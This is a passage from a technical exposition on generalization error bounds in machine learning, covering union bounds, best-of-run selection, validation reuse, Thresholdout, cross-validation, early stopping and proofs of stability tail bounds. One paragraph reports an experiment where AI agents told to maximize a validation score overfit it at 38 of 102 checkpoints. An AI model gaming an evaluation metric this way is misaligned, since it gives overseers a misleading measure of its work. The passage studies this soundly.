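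The average size of the largest error follows the same pattern. Suppose the errors $X_1, \dots, X_k$ satisfy $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda X_j} \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $\lambda > 0$, as they do for a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The exponential of the largest error is one of the $k$ exponentials, so it is at most their sum, and therefore

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_j X_j} \le \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda \max_j X_j} \le \sum_{j=1}^k \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda X_j} \le k\, e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

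(The first step is Jensen's inequality.) Taking logarithms and choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln k}/\sigma$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\max_j X_j \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

which is about $3.7\sigma$ for $k = 1{,}000$.

If we know only that each error has a root mean square of at most $\sigma$, the best general limit on the average largest error is $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, or about $32\sigma$ for 1,000 runs, because the square of the largest error is at most the sum of all the squares. Errors reach this limit when exactly one run, chosen at random, has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ and the others have none, which requires the runs to depend on each other. If each run instead has that error independently with probability $1/k$, the largest error is about $20\sigma$ on average, still more than five times the value for Gaussian tails. The second-moment bound from Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 paper limits the root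 mean square error to 0.042 for $\gamma = 0.01$ and $n = 10{,}000$, so the limit on the average largest error over 1,000 runs is 1.3, which gives no information about losses between 0 and 1.

A bound on the expected largest error also implies a tail bound. If an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/k$, then the largest of $k$ independent errors exceeds $t$ with probability about 63%. The 2018 paper uses this to prove its tail bound, by bounding the expected largest error over many hypothetical runs.

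An algorithm that uses the learner as a subroutine calls it $k$ times, and earlier results often influence later calls. If each call receives fresh data, the union bound still works because the new data are independent of everything that came before. If all calls share the same data, the stability of each call is not enough. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a sequence of stable algorithms, each depending on earlier outputs, can be unstable as a whole.

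### Choosing the run with the lowest training loss

Suppose we run the algorithm that memorizes its training set and flips a coin to decide whether to give right or wrong labels there. We run it ten times on the same training set and keep the model with the lowest training loss. With probability $1 - 2^{-10}$, or 99.9%, at least one run gives the right labels on the training set. The model we keep then has a training loss of 0 and a true loss of 1/2, so $\Delta = +1/2$. The mean of $\Delta$ is 0 for each run but 0.499 for the model we keep. The bound on the mean is correct for each run, but it does not carry over to training ten times and keeping the best model, because that is a different algorithm.

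Less extreme algorithms have a milder version of this problem. The training loss of run $j$ is its true loss minus $\Delta_j$, so a low training loss can come from a good model or from a large estimation error. Suppose that true losses and estimation errors vary independently between runs, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. The training losses then have a standard deviation of 0.014, and the lowest of ten is on average about 0.022 below their mean. On average, half of that gap comes from a lower true loss and half from a $\Delta$ about 0.011 above its mean. If all the runs had the same true loss, the whole gap would come from estimation error.

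The union bound also handles this. If training loss and true loss differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in all $k$ runs at once, they also do so in the selected run, however it was chosen. When the selected run is the one with the lowest training loss, its true loss is also close to the lowest among the runs. Its true loss is at most its training loss plus $\varepsilon$. Its training loss is no higher than that of the run with the lowest true loss, which is at most that run's true loss plus $\varepsilon$. The selected run's true loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ above the lowest true loss. The coin-flip algorithm has no useful $\varepsilon$, since even a single run is off by 1/2.

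### Measured differences between training runs

The more the runs differ, the more the selected run's result can reflect luck. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PolyPythias* with fifty pre-training runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same code, hyperparameters and text collection. Within each size, the runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the documents.

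Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between seeds. On four tasks where every model size beat chance, only two of the fifty runs ended more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, both with 410 million parameters. A bell curve puts about one result in twenty that far out, so chance alone could explain two outliers. But the training loss spiked in these two runs and in no others, which is better evidence that something went wrong. Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers. Two seeds of the same model agreed at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

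These numbers measure variation between runs, not $\Delta$. $\Delta$ compares one model's training loss with its true loss, whereas van der Wal and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of different models. Fifty runs could have identical benchmark scores and still all have the same large $\Delta$. The runs also used the same text collection, so the study leaves out the variation that a new draw of training data would add. In addition, 410 million parameters is small by current standards.

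A few measurements exist for other settings. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens (word pieces). The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, and nearly as large when only one of them did. If someone trained ten such models and reported the best, its loss would on average be about 0.013 lower than a typical run's, without any improvement in the method.

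In larger models, how much results vary between seeds depends on the benchmark. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. But on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, the measured effect of the training method it studies ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between seeds in eight runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with a fixed data order.

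Variation between runs can also exceed the sampling error of the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark at ±3.4 percentage points and the variation between fine-tuning runs at roughly twice that. An error bar calculated only from the number of questions is therefore too narrow for deciding which of two training methods is better.

### Tuning on a validation set

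A validation set consists of examples that had no part in training. Suppose we train $k$ candidates, with different hyperparameters or seeds, and only then look at their losses on $m$ validation examples. Each candidate is a fixed model as far as those examples are concerned, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. With the union bound, every validation loss is within

$$\varepsilon = L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2m}}$$

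of the true loss, except with probability $\delta$. For $m = 10{,}000$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 0.016 for one model, 0.025 for a thousand and 0.031 for a million. The learning algorithm does not have to be stable. Even the coin-flip algorithm does no harm here, because all its models have a loss of 1/2 on new inputs and their validation losses show it.

The chosen model's validation loss still underestimates its true loss on average, but by no more than these limits. By the same argument as for training loss, the chosen model's true loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most $2\varepsilon$, which is 0.05 for a thousand candidates.

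With small validation sets the limits are much weaker. For 500 candidates and 100 validation examples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.24. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines what happens in practice, using tuning runs from seven published collections. The incumbent is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far in a search. Overtuning is the amount by which the current incumbent's test error exceeds the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point. The paper divides this amount by the largest improvement that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration, so a value of 1 means the search lost all the progress it had made.

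About 60% of the tuning runs had no overtuning, and 70% had an overtuning ratio below 0.1. In about 10% the ratio was above 1, so the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test metric by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unreliable there. Some collections had almost no overtuning, while in others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had a ratio above 1.

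One collection of 14,400 random searches, each of 500 configurations, systematically varied the size of the data set and the validation method. Going from 500 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Replacing a single validation split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds by almost 40%. Longer searches increased the odds, but the effect levelled off, which fits the formula, since the number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because a search that stops too soon can miss truly better configurations.

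Tuning can select a good candidate even when validation and test error differ greatly. If all validation errors are too low by the same amount, for example, they still rank the candidates correctly. The bound of $2\varepsilon$ covers the worst case, in which the validation error is too low for the chosen candidate and too high for the best one.

### When later candidates depend on earlier scores

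The calculation for 1,000 candidates assumes that none of them depends on the validation set. In practice, people look at the scores before deciding what to try next, so the next candidate depends on the validation set and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that the labels are fair coin flips, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 1/2. Someone submits 1,001 classifiers that assign labels at random and learns only whether each one is right on more than half of 10,000 validation examples. They reverse the answers of every classifier that is not, then combine all 1,001 by majority vote. Each classifier is now right on about 50.4% of the validation examples, and these small advantages add up, so the vote is right on about 60%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, so its validation score is off by about 0.10. The original classifiers' scores are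 very probably all within 0.025 of their true accuracy, which was the limit for about a thousand fixed models. The vote exceeds that limit because it was built using those scores.

Counting the possible answers gives a valid limit again. There are $2^{1001}$ possible sequences of 1,001 yes-or-no answers, and each leads to one final model that we could in principle write down before seeing the validation data. A union bound over these models gives a limit of 0.19, and the vote stays within it. Dwork and colleagues state the general principle that if the earlier results fit into $b$ bits and the next analysis fails with probability at most $\beta$ for any fixed earlier results, then it fails with probability at most $2^b\beta$ when it depends on them. Using a fresh part of the validation set in each round would restore independence, but with a thousand rounds each part would have only ten examples.

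Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits how much an analyst learns about a holdout set (another name for a validation or test set). For each function the analyst submits, such as the loss of a candidate, Thresholdout compares the function's average on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout average is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and reduces a budget by one. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

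The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that replacing one holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer. This is also a form of stability, but unlike uniform stability it still holds under adaptive use, because a chain of differentially private steps is itself differentially private, with somewhat weaker parameters. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting, but the constants are large. For 1,000 questions, answers within 0.05 of the truth, a failure probability of 0.01 and a budget of one, their theorem requires about 8 million holdout examples, whereas about 2,400 are enough for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

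It is less clear how often adaptive reuse causes trouble outside constructed examples. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same authors, cited Kaggle competitions, where scores on a reused test set often turned out too optimistic. Later, larger studies were more reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two from 2019. Roelofs and co-authors examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and co-authors built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but models that scored higher on the old sets mostly scored higher on the new ones too.

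Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful training strategies have short descriptions, so that few bits of the validation set end up in the final model. They tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight data sets. In one experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat their previous best. They did at least as well with these one-bit answers as with full scores.

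One-bit answers also make the count much smaller than in the voting example. With at most $T$ submissions, there are $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible histories up to the $j$-th improvement, because only the positions of the improvements matter and the first model always counts as an improvement. For 50 submissions, at most seven improvements, 5,000 validation examples and an overall failure probability of 0.05, the limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, and it holds at all the improvements simultaneously. On the five classification tasks, the measured differences between validation and holdout accuracy were between 0 and 1.9 points.

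The agents sometimes overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. A new agent given only a description of the strategy, at most 128 tokens long, failed to reproduce the validation score at each of these 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64. So the limited overfitting in the main experiments depended on what the agents could see and what they were told to do.

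Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the counting argument to systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep a change if it improves their score on a fixed benchmark. They separate three sources of wrongly accepted changes: picking the best of several candidates in one round, testing over many rounds, and candidates that depend on earlier results. Their method returns only the decision to accept or reject, so with $K$ candidates per round there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories with $p$ accepted changes before round $t$. The method divides the failure probability among all of them.

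Their experiment used a language model to improve a classifier over 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round and thirty repetitions. With 2,000 evaluation examples, always accepting the best-scoring candidate led to about 390 accepted changes, 75 of which did not improve accuracy on a large separate test set. The method of Sun and colleagues accepted no such changes. But final accuracy was practically the same under both rules, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, so the wrong changes did little lasting harm. An ordinary union bound over all 1,600 candidates, which ignores the dependence on earlier results, also accepted no wrong changes. It was much more conservative and gained only 2.35 points, but with 10,000 evaluation examples it gained 6.90, close to the new method's 7.19. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of dividing the failure probability well more clearly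 than it shows the damage from adaptive dependence.

With enough data, a simpler remedy is available. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) leaves the search unrestricted, freezes the selected models at the end and evaluates them once on data that the search never used. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as it would to any fixed model.

### Cross-validation

When data are scarce, people often use cross-validation instead of a separate validation set. They divide the $n$ examples into $K$ equal parts and train $K$ models, leaving out a different part each time. They then compute each model's loss on the part left out of its training and average these losses. In leave-one-out cross-validation, $K = n$.

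When cross-validation uses few parts, we can show that its score is close to the models' average true loss without assuming stability. For 10,000 examples and five parts, each model has 2,000 fresh test examples. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the five models put the score within 0.042 of that average with probability at least 0.99. But the final model is usually a sixth one, trained on all the data. To compare its loss with theirs, we need to bound how much the loss changes when 2,000 training examples are removed, and a stability bound for one example, multiplied by 2,000, is rarely small. With leave-one-out, each model lacks only one example, so it is close to the final model if the algorithm is stable. But each model has only one test example, and the $n$ models share nearly all their data, so the $n$ losses are not independent.

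Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, sets out what stability gives in the leave-one-out case. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that removing one example changes the loss at a fresh point by at most $\epsilon$ on average, in absolute value. If $\hat R_{cv}$ is the leave-one-out score, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat R_{cv} - R(S)\big)^2 \le \frac{1}{n} + 6\epsilon.$$

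The proof expands the square and swaps examples in the resulting products, much as in the proof of the bound on the mean of $\Delta$. For an exponential tail, Lei requires that replacing one example never change the loss at a fresh point by more than $\epsilon$. Replacing example $i$ then changes the leave-one-out score by at most $1/n + \epsilon$: its own loss may change completely but counts only $1/n$, and each of the other losses changes by at most $\epsilon$. The bounded-differences inequality gives

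$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_{cv} - \mu_{n-1}| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{n(1/n+\epsilon)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_{n-1}$ is the average true loss over random training sets of $n-1$ examples. The table shows both bounds for $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, using the same $\epsilon$ for the average and the worst-case condition.

| ε | Root mean square | Chebyshev | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
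| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.033 |
| 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.5 (no information) | 1.6 (no information) |

The tail bound is much better at the same $\epsilon$, but it requires more of the algorithm. As $n$ grows, it shrinks only if $\epsilon$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas the mean-square bound shrinks to 0 whenever $\epsilon$ does. The bounds also apply to different quantities, the mean-square bound to the true loss of the model trained on the actual data and the tail bound to an average over training sets.

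Someone who compares $k$ configurations by cross-validation can also apply the union bound to these tails. But cross-validation may not select the best configuration even if the error in each score is small. Lei notes that ordinary cross-validation can have a fixed chance of preferring a slightly too complex model to the right one, however large $n$ is, because the difference between their true losses shrinks along with the noise in the scores.

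### Early stopping

Gradient descent produces a model after each step, and the training loss usually falls as the steps proceed. Fixing the number of steps $t$ in advance gives an algorithm with its own stability value $\gamma_t$. A common alternative is to stop as soon as the training loss falls below a threshold. The stopping step then depends on the data, so training may stop at different steps on two training sets that differ in one example.

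Suppose the depot, which predicts battery use between 0 and 1, uses an optimizer with only two steps. It predicts 0 after step 1 and 1 after step 2, regardless of the records. The prediction after each step doesn't depend on the data, so $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0$. Now suppose the optimizer stops after step 1 if the training loss is below 0.25, and otherwise goes on to step 2. Changing one record can move the training loss from just below 0.25 to just above it. The prediction then jumps from 0 to 1, and so does the squared error at a test point whose true value is 0. With the stopping rule, the algorithm therefore has $\gamma = 1$, the worst possible value. Something similar can happen in a real training run if the loss stays near the threshold for a long time, because a small change in the data can then delay the stop by thousands of steps.

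The algorithm loses stability here, but the estimation error is still small because the algorithm can output only two models, both fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the two models limits the error to 0.017 for 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.01$, compared with 0.016 for one fixed model.

The same repair works for $T$ checkpoints, which are the steps at which the rule may stop. If the algorithm that runs for exactly $t$ steps satisfies the tail bound for uniformly stable algorithms, we can apply it with failure probability $\delta/T$ at each checkpoint. Then, except with probability $\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

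$$|\Delta_t| \lesssim \gamma_t \log\frac{T}{\delta} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log(T/\delta)}{n}} \quad \text{for all } T \text{ checkpoints at once}.$$

The bound holds at every checkpoint, so it holds at the one where training stops, even if a person chooses when to stop while watching the loss. For $T = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithm rises from $\ln(1/\delta) = 4.6$ to $\ln(T/\delta) = 16.1$. This makes the stability term 3.5 times as large and the sampling error term 1.9 times as large. With Markov's inequality, the bound would become 100,000 times as large.

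Bounds on the mean at each step give no such protection. Suppose the coin-flip algorithm flips a new coin at every step and stops when its training loss is 0. The mean of $\Delta_t$ is 0 for every fixed $t$. But the algorithm stops after two steps on average, and $\Delta_t$ is always $+1/2$ at the step where it stops.

The logarithm is smaller if the rule checks the loss less often. Checking every 1,000 steps gives 100 checkpoints and reduces the logarithm to 9.2. If the length of training isn't known in advance, we can give step $t$ a failure probability of $\delta/(t(t+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ over any number of steps, and Sun and colleagues use the same weights for their rounds. The logarithm at step 100,000 is then 27.6. These limits are probably too cautious, because models from neighbouring steps are nearly the same and tend to fail together, but the union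 bound counts each failure separately.

Many people stop training when the loss on a validation set no longer improves. If they use the validation set only to decide when to stop, the checkpoints don't depend on the validation data, so the algorithm does not have to be stable. With 100,000 checkpoints and 10,000 validation examples, every validation loss is within 0.029 of the true loss with probability at least 0.99.

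This changes if the validation loss also controls training, for example through a rule that halves the step size whenever progress stalls. Later models then depend on earlier validation scores, so we have to count histories again. With 100 checks and at most five halvings, there are about 79 million possible step-size schedules, each with 100 checkpoints. The limit for 10,000 validation examples becomes 0.037.

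## How high-probability bounds are proved

A union bound over runs or checkpoints requires a tail bound for a single run. The swapping argument does not give one, because it bounds only the mean of $\Delta$. Between 2002 and 2026, researchers proved five tail bounds for uniformly stable algorithms. The later proofs rely increasingly on the fact that $\Delta$ is an average of $n$ errors, one per training example, that are only weakly correlated.

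When $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the bound on the mean is also $1/\sqrt{n}$, about as small as the sampling error, so we would hope for a tail bound of the same size. The 2002 proof gives only a vacuous bound in this case.

### One sensitivity for the whole error

Replace one training example and ask how far $\Delta$ can move. The loss at every point changes by at most $\gamma$, so the true loss changes by at most $\gamma$ too. In the training loss, the $n-1$ examples that stay put each change by at most $\gamma$, and the replaced position counts only $1/n$. Together, $\Delta$ changes by at most

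$$c = 2\gamma + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The bounded-differences inequality turns this into a tail. If $F$ is a function of $n$ independent inputs, and replacing the $i$-th input changes $F$ by at most $c_i$, then

$$\Pr\big(F - \mathbb{E}F \ge t\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

The usual proof, which *Lipschitz Functions on Sparse Graphs II* (2026) sketches in a few lines, reveals the inputs one at a time. Let $M_i$ be the average of $F$ once the first $i$ inputs are known, so that $M_0 = \mathbb{E}F$ and $M_n = F$. Each step $M_i - M_{i-1}$ has mean 0 given the past, and its possible values span an interval no longer than $c_i$. For such a variable, Hoeffding's lemma says that the mean of $e^{\lambda(M_i - M_{i-1})}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2 c_i^2/8}$. Multiplying over the $n$ steps gives

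$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(F - \mathbb{E}F)} \le e^{\lambda^2 \sum_i c_i^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality for this exponential then limits the probability by $e^{-\lambda t + \lambda^2\sum_i c_i^2/8}$, and $\lambda = 4t/\sum_i c_i^2$ is the best choice.

The factor $\sqrt{n}$ comes from the sum of squares. Here $\sum_i c_i^2 = nc^2$, so $n$ steps of size $c$ carry $F$ a distance of order $c\sqrt{n}$. Solving for $t$ and adding the bound $\gamma$ on the mean, we get, except with probability $\delta$,

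$$\Delta \le \gamma + \left(2\gamma\sqrt{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

This is the 2002 bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff, written for stability under replacement. When $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the term $2\gamma\sqrt{n}$ equals 2 for every sample size. At $\delta = 0.01$ the bound's limit is then slightly above 3, which is uninformative because $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1.

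A sum of $n$ fair signs, each multiplied by $c/2$, has sensitivity $c$ in every input and a standard deviation of $c\sqrt{n}/2$, so sensitivity alone cannot give a bound of smaller order than the inequality does. A better bound has to use some other property of $\Delta$.

### Error terms that barely correlate

By definition, $\Delta$ is the average over $i$ of $R(S) - \ell(A(S), z_i)$. These terms are awkward because the model has trained on $z_i$. We can get rid of that dependence by putting a fresh example $z_i'$ in the place of $z_i$ during training and averaging over it:

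$$g_i = \mathbb{E}_{z_i'}\big[R(S^{(i)}) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i)\big].$$

Bousquet and colleagues built their 2020 proof on these functions, and the earlier proofs use close relatives of them. Four properties matter:

- The average of the $g_i$ differs from $\Delta$ by at most $2\gamma$, because one replacement changes the true loss by at most $\gamma$ and the loss at $z_i$ by at most $\gamma$.
- If we fix the other examples and average $g_i$ over $z_i$, the result is 0, because $z_i$ is then an ordinary fresh test point.
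- Replacing some other example $z_j$ changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$.
- Every $g_i$ lies between $-L$ and $L$.

Now take two different positions $i$ and $j$. Let $g_i^{(j)}$ be $g_i$ with $z_j$ replaced by a fresh example, and $g_j^{(i)}$ the reverse. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,g_i g_j = \mathbb{E}\big(g_i - g_i^{(j)}\big)\big(g_j - g_j^{(i)}\big).$$

This follows from multiplying out the right-hand side, because the three extra products all have mean 0. For example, $g_i^{(j)} g_j$ has mean 0 because $g_i^{(j)}$ does not involve $z_j$ and $g_j$ averages to 0 over $z_j$. The same argument applies to the other two. Each bracket on the right is at most $2\gamma$ in size, so the correlation between two error terms is at most $4\gamma^2$.

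The second moment follows at once. The square of the average of the $g_i$ contains $n$ squares, each at most 1, and $n(n-1)$ cross terms with mean at most $4\gamma^2$. After division by $n^2$ its mean is at most $4\gamma^2 + 1/n$. Going back from the $g_i$ to $\Delta$ costs at most $2\gamma$, and since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta^2 \le 2\left(4\gamma^2 + \frac{1}{n}\right) + 2(2\gamma)^2 = 16\gamma^2 + \frac{2}{n}.$$

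Feldman and Vondrák proved this bound in 2018 with a slightly longer version of the correlation step. At $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$ the bound equals $18/n$, so the root mean square error is at most about $4.2/\sqrt{n}$. The 2002 tail bound is useless at this value of $\gamma$. In the coin-flip example, by contrast, every cross term was 1/4.

The 2002 argument loses a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ because it doesn't use the fact that the $g_i$ are nearly uncorrelated. Once $z_i$ is fixed, $g_i$ is a function of the other $n-1$ examples with sensitivity $2\gamma$, so it can fluctuate by an amount of order $\gamma\sqrt{n}$, which is a constant when $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$. Bousquet and colleagues show that adding up the sizes of these $n$ fluctuations reproduces the 2002 bound. That sum would be the same if all $n$ fluctuations were the same random variable. Because they are nearly uncorrelated, their average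 is smaller than each of them by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$.

Replacing Chebyshev's factor of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ with a logarithm requires bounding much higher moments, or an exponential moment, and looking at pairs of error terms isn't enough to do that.

### Selecting the worst of many imagined runs

The first tail bound to improve on the 2002 bound came from the same 2018 paper. Feldman and Vondrák imagine $m$ independent runs on separate training sets, with errors $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$. Let $W$ be the expected value of the largest error, counted as 0 if all the errors are negative. By Markov's inequality, the largest error exceeds $2W$ with probability at most 1/2. If a single run's error exceeds $2W$ with probability $q$, then all $m$ errors stay at or below $2W$ with probability $(1-q)^m$. This must be at least 1/2, so $q \le \ln(2)/m$. Setting $m = \ln(2)/\delta$ makes $q$ at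 most $\delta$, so an upper bound on $W$ gives a tail bound for one run. At $\delta = 0.01$, the proof uses about 70 imagined runs.

The proof bounds $W$ by picking one of the runs at random, giving runs with larger errors a higher probability. Run $j$ has probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon\Delta_j/(2c)}$, where $c = 2\gamma + 1/n$ is the sensitivity of $\Delta$, and there is one additional option with error 0. A larger $\varepsilon$ favours the worst run more strongly.

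- The chosen run is nearly the worst one. Its mean error falls short of $W$ by at most $(2c/\varepsilon)\ln(m+1)$, which shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows.
- The choice is stable. Replacing one example changes the error of one run by at most $c$, so it changes the probability of any choice by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. In other words, the selection is differentially private.

The swapping argument survives a stable selection. When we swap a training example for a fresh one, the loss changes by at most $\gamma$ and the probability of selecting that run by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The mean error of the chosen run is therefore at most $\gamma + e^\varepsilon - 1$, and

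$$W \le \gamma + (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \frac{2c}{\varepsilon}\ln(m+1).$$

For small $\varepsilon$ the middle term is about $\varepsilon$. It balances the last term when $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{c\log m}$, and the result is

$$\Delta \le 8\sqrt{\left(2\gamma + \frac{1}{n}\right)\ln\frac{8}{\delta}} \quad \text{except with probability } \delta.$$

At $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$ this is of order $n^{-1/4}$, which shrinks more slowly than the $n^{-1/2}$ that the second moment suggests. The square root of $\gamma$ arises because the proof balances a term in $\varepsilon$ against a term in $1/\varepsilon$. The sensitivity of $\Delta$ matters more in this proof than $\gamma$ itself. If $\Delta$ has a smaller sensitivity $c$ for a particular algorithm, the same steps give an error of order $\sqrt{c\log(1/\delta)} + \gamma$.

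### Shrinking the data set and the range

The next year, Feldman and Vondrák proved the same $\sqrt{\gamma}$ bound much more simply. They split the training set into blocks of $n'$ examples. The estimation error is the average of the errors on the blocks, and if the examples outside one block are held fixed, the algorithm is a $\gamma$-stable algorithm with $n'$ training examples. The 2002 argument then gives an error bound of order $\gamma\sqrt{n'} + 1/\sqrt{n'}$ for each block, and a union bound covers all the blocks. The best block size is $n' = 1/\gamma$, which gives $2\sqrt{\gamma}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, blocks of 100 examples reduce the bound from about 1 to 0.2.

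To get from $\sqrt{\gamma}$ to $\gamma$, they combined this with a way to shrink the range of the losses. For a fixed test point $z$, the loss is a function of the training set with sensitivity $\gamma$, so by the bounded-differences inequality it nearly always stays within about $\gamma\sqrt{n}$ of its mean over training sets, $\phi(z)$. Subtracting $\phi$ from the loss leaves a remainder with a range of about $\gamma\sqrt{n}$, once we clip the rare values that fall outside it. The function $\phi$ itself contributes only ordinary sampling error, because it does not depend on the data.

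Suppose that the range is $R$ and $\gamma = R/\sqrt{n}$. Neither operation helps much alone, but they help in turn:

1. Cut the training set into four blocks and look at one of them, with $n/4$ examples.
2. The loss now stays within about $\gamma\sqrt{n/4} = R/2$ of its mean, so the range can shrink to $R/2$.
3. The new problem has range $R/2$ and $n/4$ examples. The ratio of the range to the root of the sample size is still $\gamma$, so we can start again.

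Each round adds a sampling error of order $R/\sqrt{n}$. This ratio equals $\gamma$ in every round because the range and the square root of the sample size both halve each time. The data run out after about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ rounds, or about seven rounds starting from $n = 10{,}000$. The total error is $\gamma$ times the number of rounds, with another logarithmic factor from the clipping and the union bounds.

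The hard part was the clipping. The argument requires that each error term average to 0 over a fresh test point, and cutting off values can shift that average. Subtracting the new mean repairs the shift but can double the stability parameter, and repeated doubling would leave a bound of $\gamma \cdot 2^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$. Feldman and Vondrák instead let the clipping interval depend on the training set. They place it so that the amounts cut off at the top and at the bottom are equal, and the mean stays at 0. Replacing one example moves such an interval by at most $\gamma$, so the clipped loss is still $\gamma$-stable. They obtained, up to a constant,

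$$|\Delta| \lesssim \gamma\log n\,\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

An algorithm with $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore has, apart from logarithms, the same estimation error as one that ignores its data.

### A shorter proof by nested halvings

The 2020 proof by Bousquet and colleagues still divides the data repeatedly but needs neither clipping nor union bounds. It uses the $p$-th moment norm, $\|X\|_p$, which satisfies the triangle inequality, so the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The rest of the proof relies on two standard facts, valid for $p \ge 2$.

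- **Bounded differences for moments.** If $F$ depends on $m$ independent inputs and has sensitivity $b$ in each, then $\|F - \mathbb{E}F\|_p \le 2b\sqrt{pm}$.
- **Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality.** If $m$ independent variables have mean 0 and norm at most $x$, the norm of their sum is at most $3x\sqrt{2pm}$.

We assume for now that $n = 2^k$. At level 0, each example is its own block. At level 1 the blocks are pairs of neighbours, at level 2 they are groups of four, and at level $k$ a single block contains all the examples. With $n = 8$, example 3 belongs to the blocks $\{3\}$, $\{3,4\}$, $\{1,2,3,4\}$ and $\{1,\dots,8\}$.

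Let $g_{i,l}$ be the function $g_i$ after averaging over all the examples in its level-$l$ block except $z_i$ itself. At level 0 there is nothing to average, so $g_{i,0} = g_i$. At level $k$ only $z_i$ is left. The steps in between form a telescoping sum:

$$g_i = g_{i,k} + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\big(g_{i,l} - g_{i,l+1}\big).$$

Add this up over all $i$. The terms $g_{i,k}$ are independent of each other, because each depends on one example only. They have mean 0 and lie between $-L$ and $L$, so replacing one example changes their sum by at most $2L$, and

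$$\Big\|\sum_i g_{i,k}\Big\|_p \le 4L\sqrt{pn}.$$

This will become the sampling error. The differences between levels will become the stability term, and we can bound them level by level.

**One difference.** Going from $g_{i,l}$ to $g_{i,l+1}$ means averaging over the $2^l$ examples in the other half of the larger block. Replacing any one of them changes $g_{i,l}$ by at most $2\gamma$, since averaging never increases a sensitivity. Bounded differences for moments gives

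$$\|g_{i,l} - g_{i,l+1}\|_p \le 4\gamma\sqrt{p\,2^l}.$$

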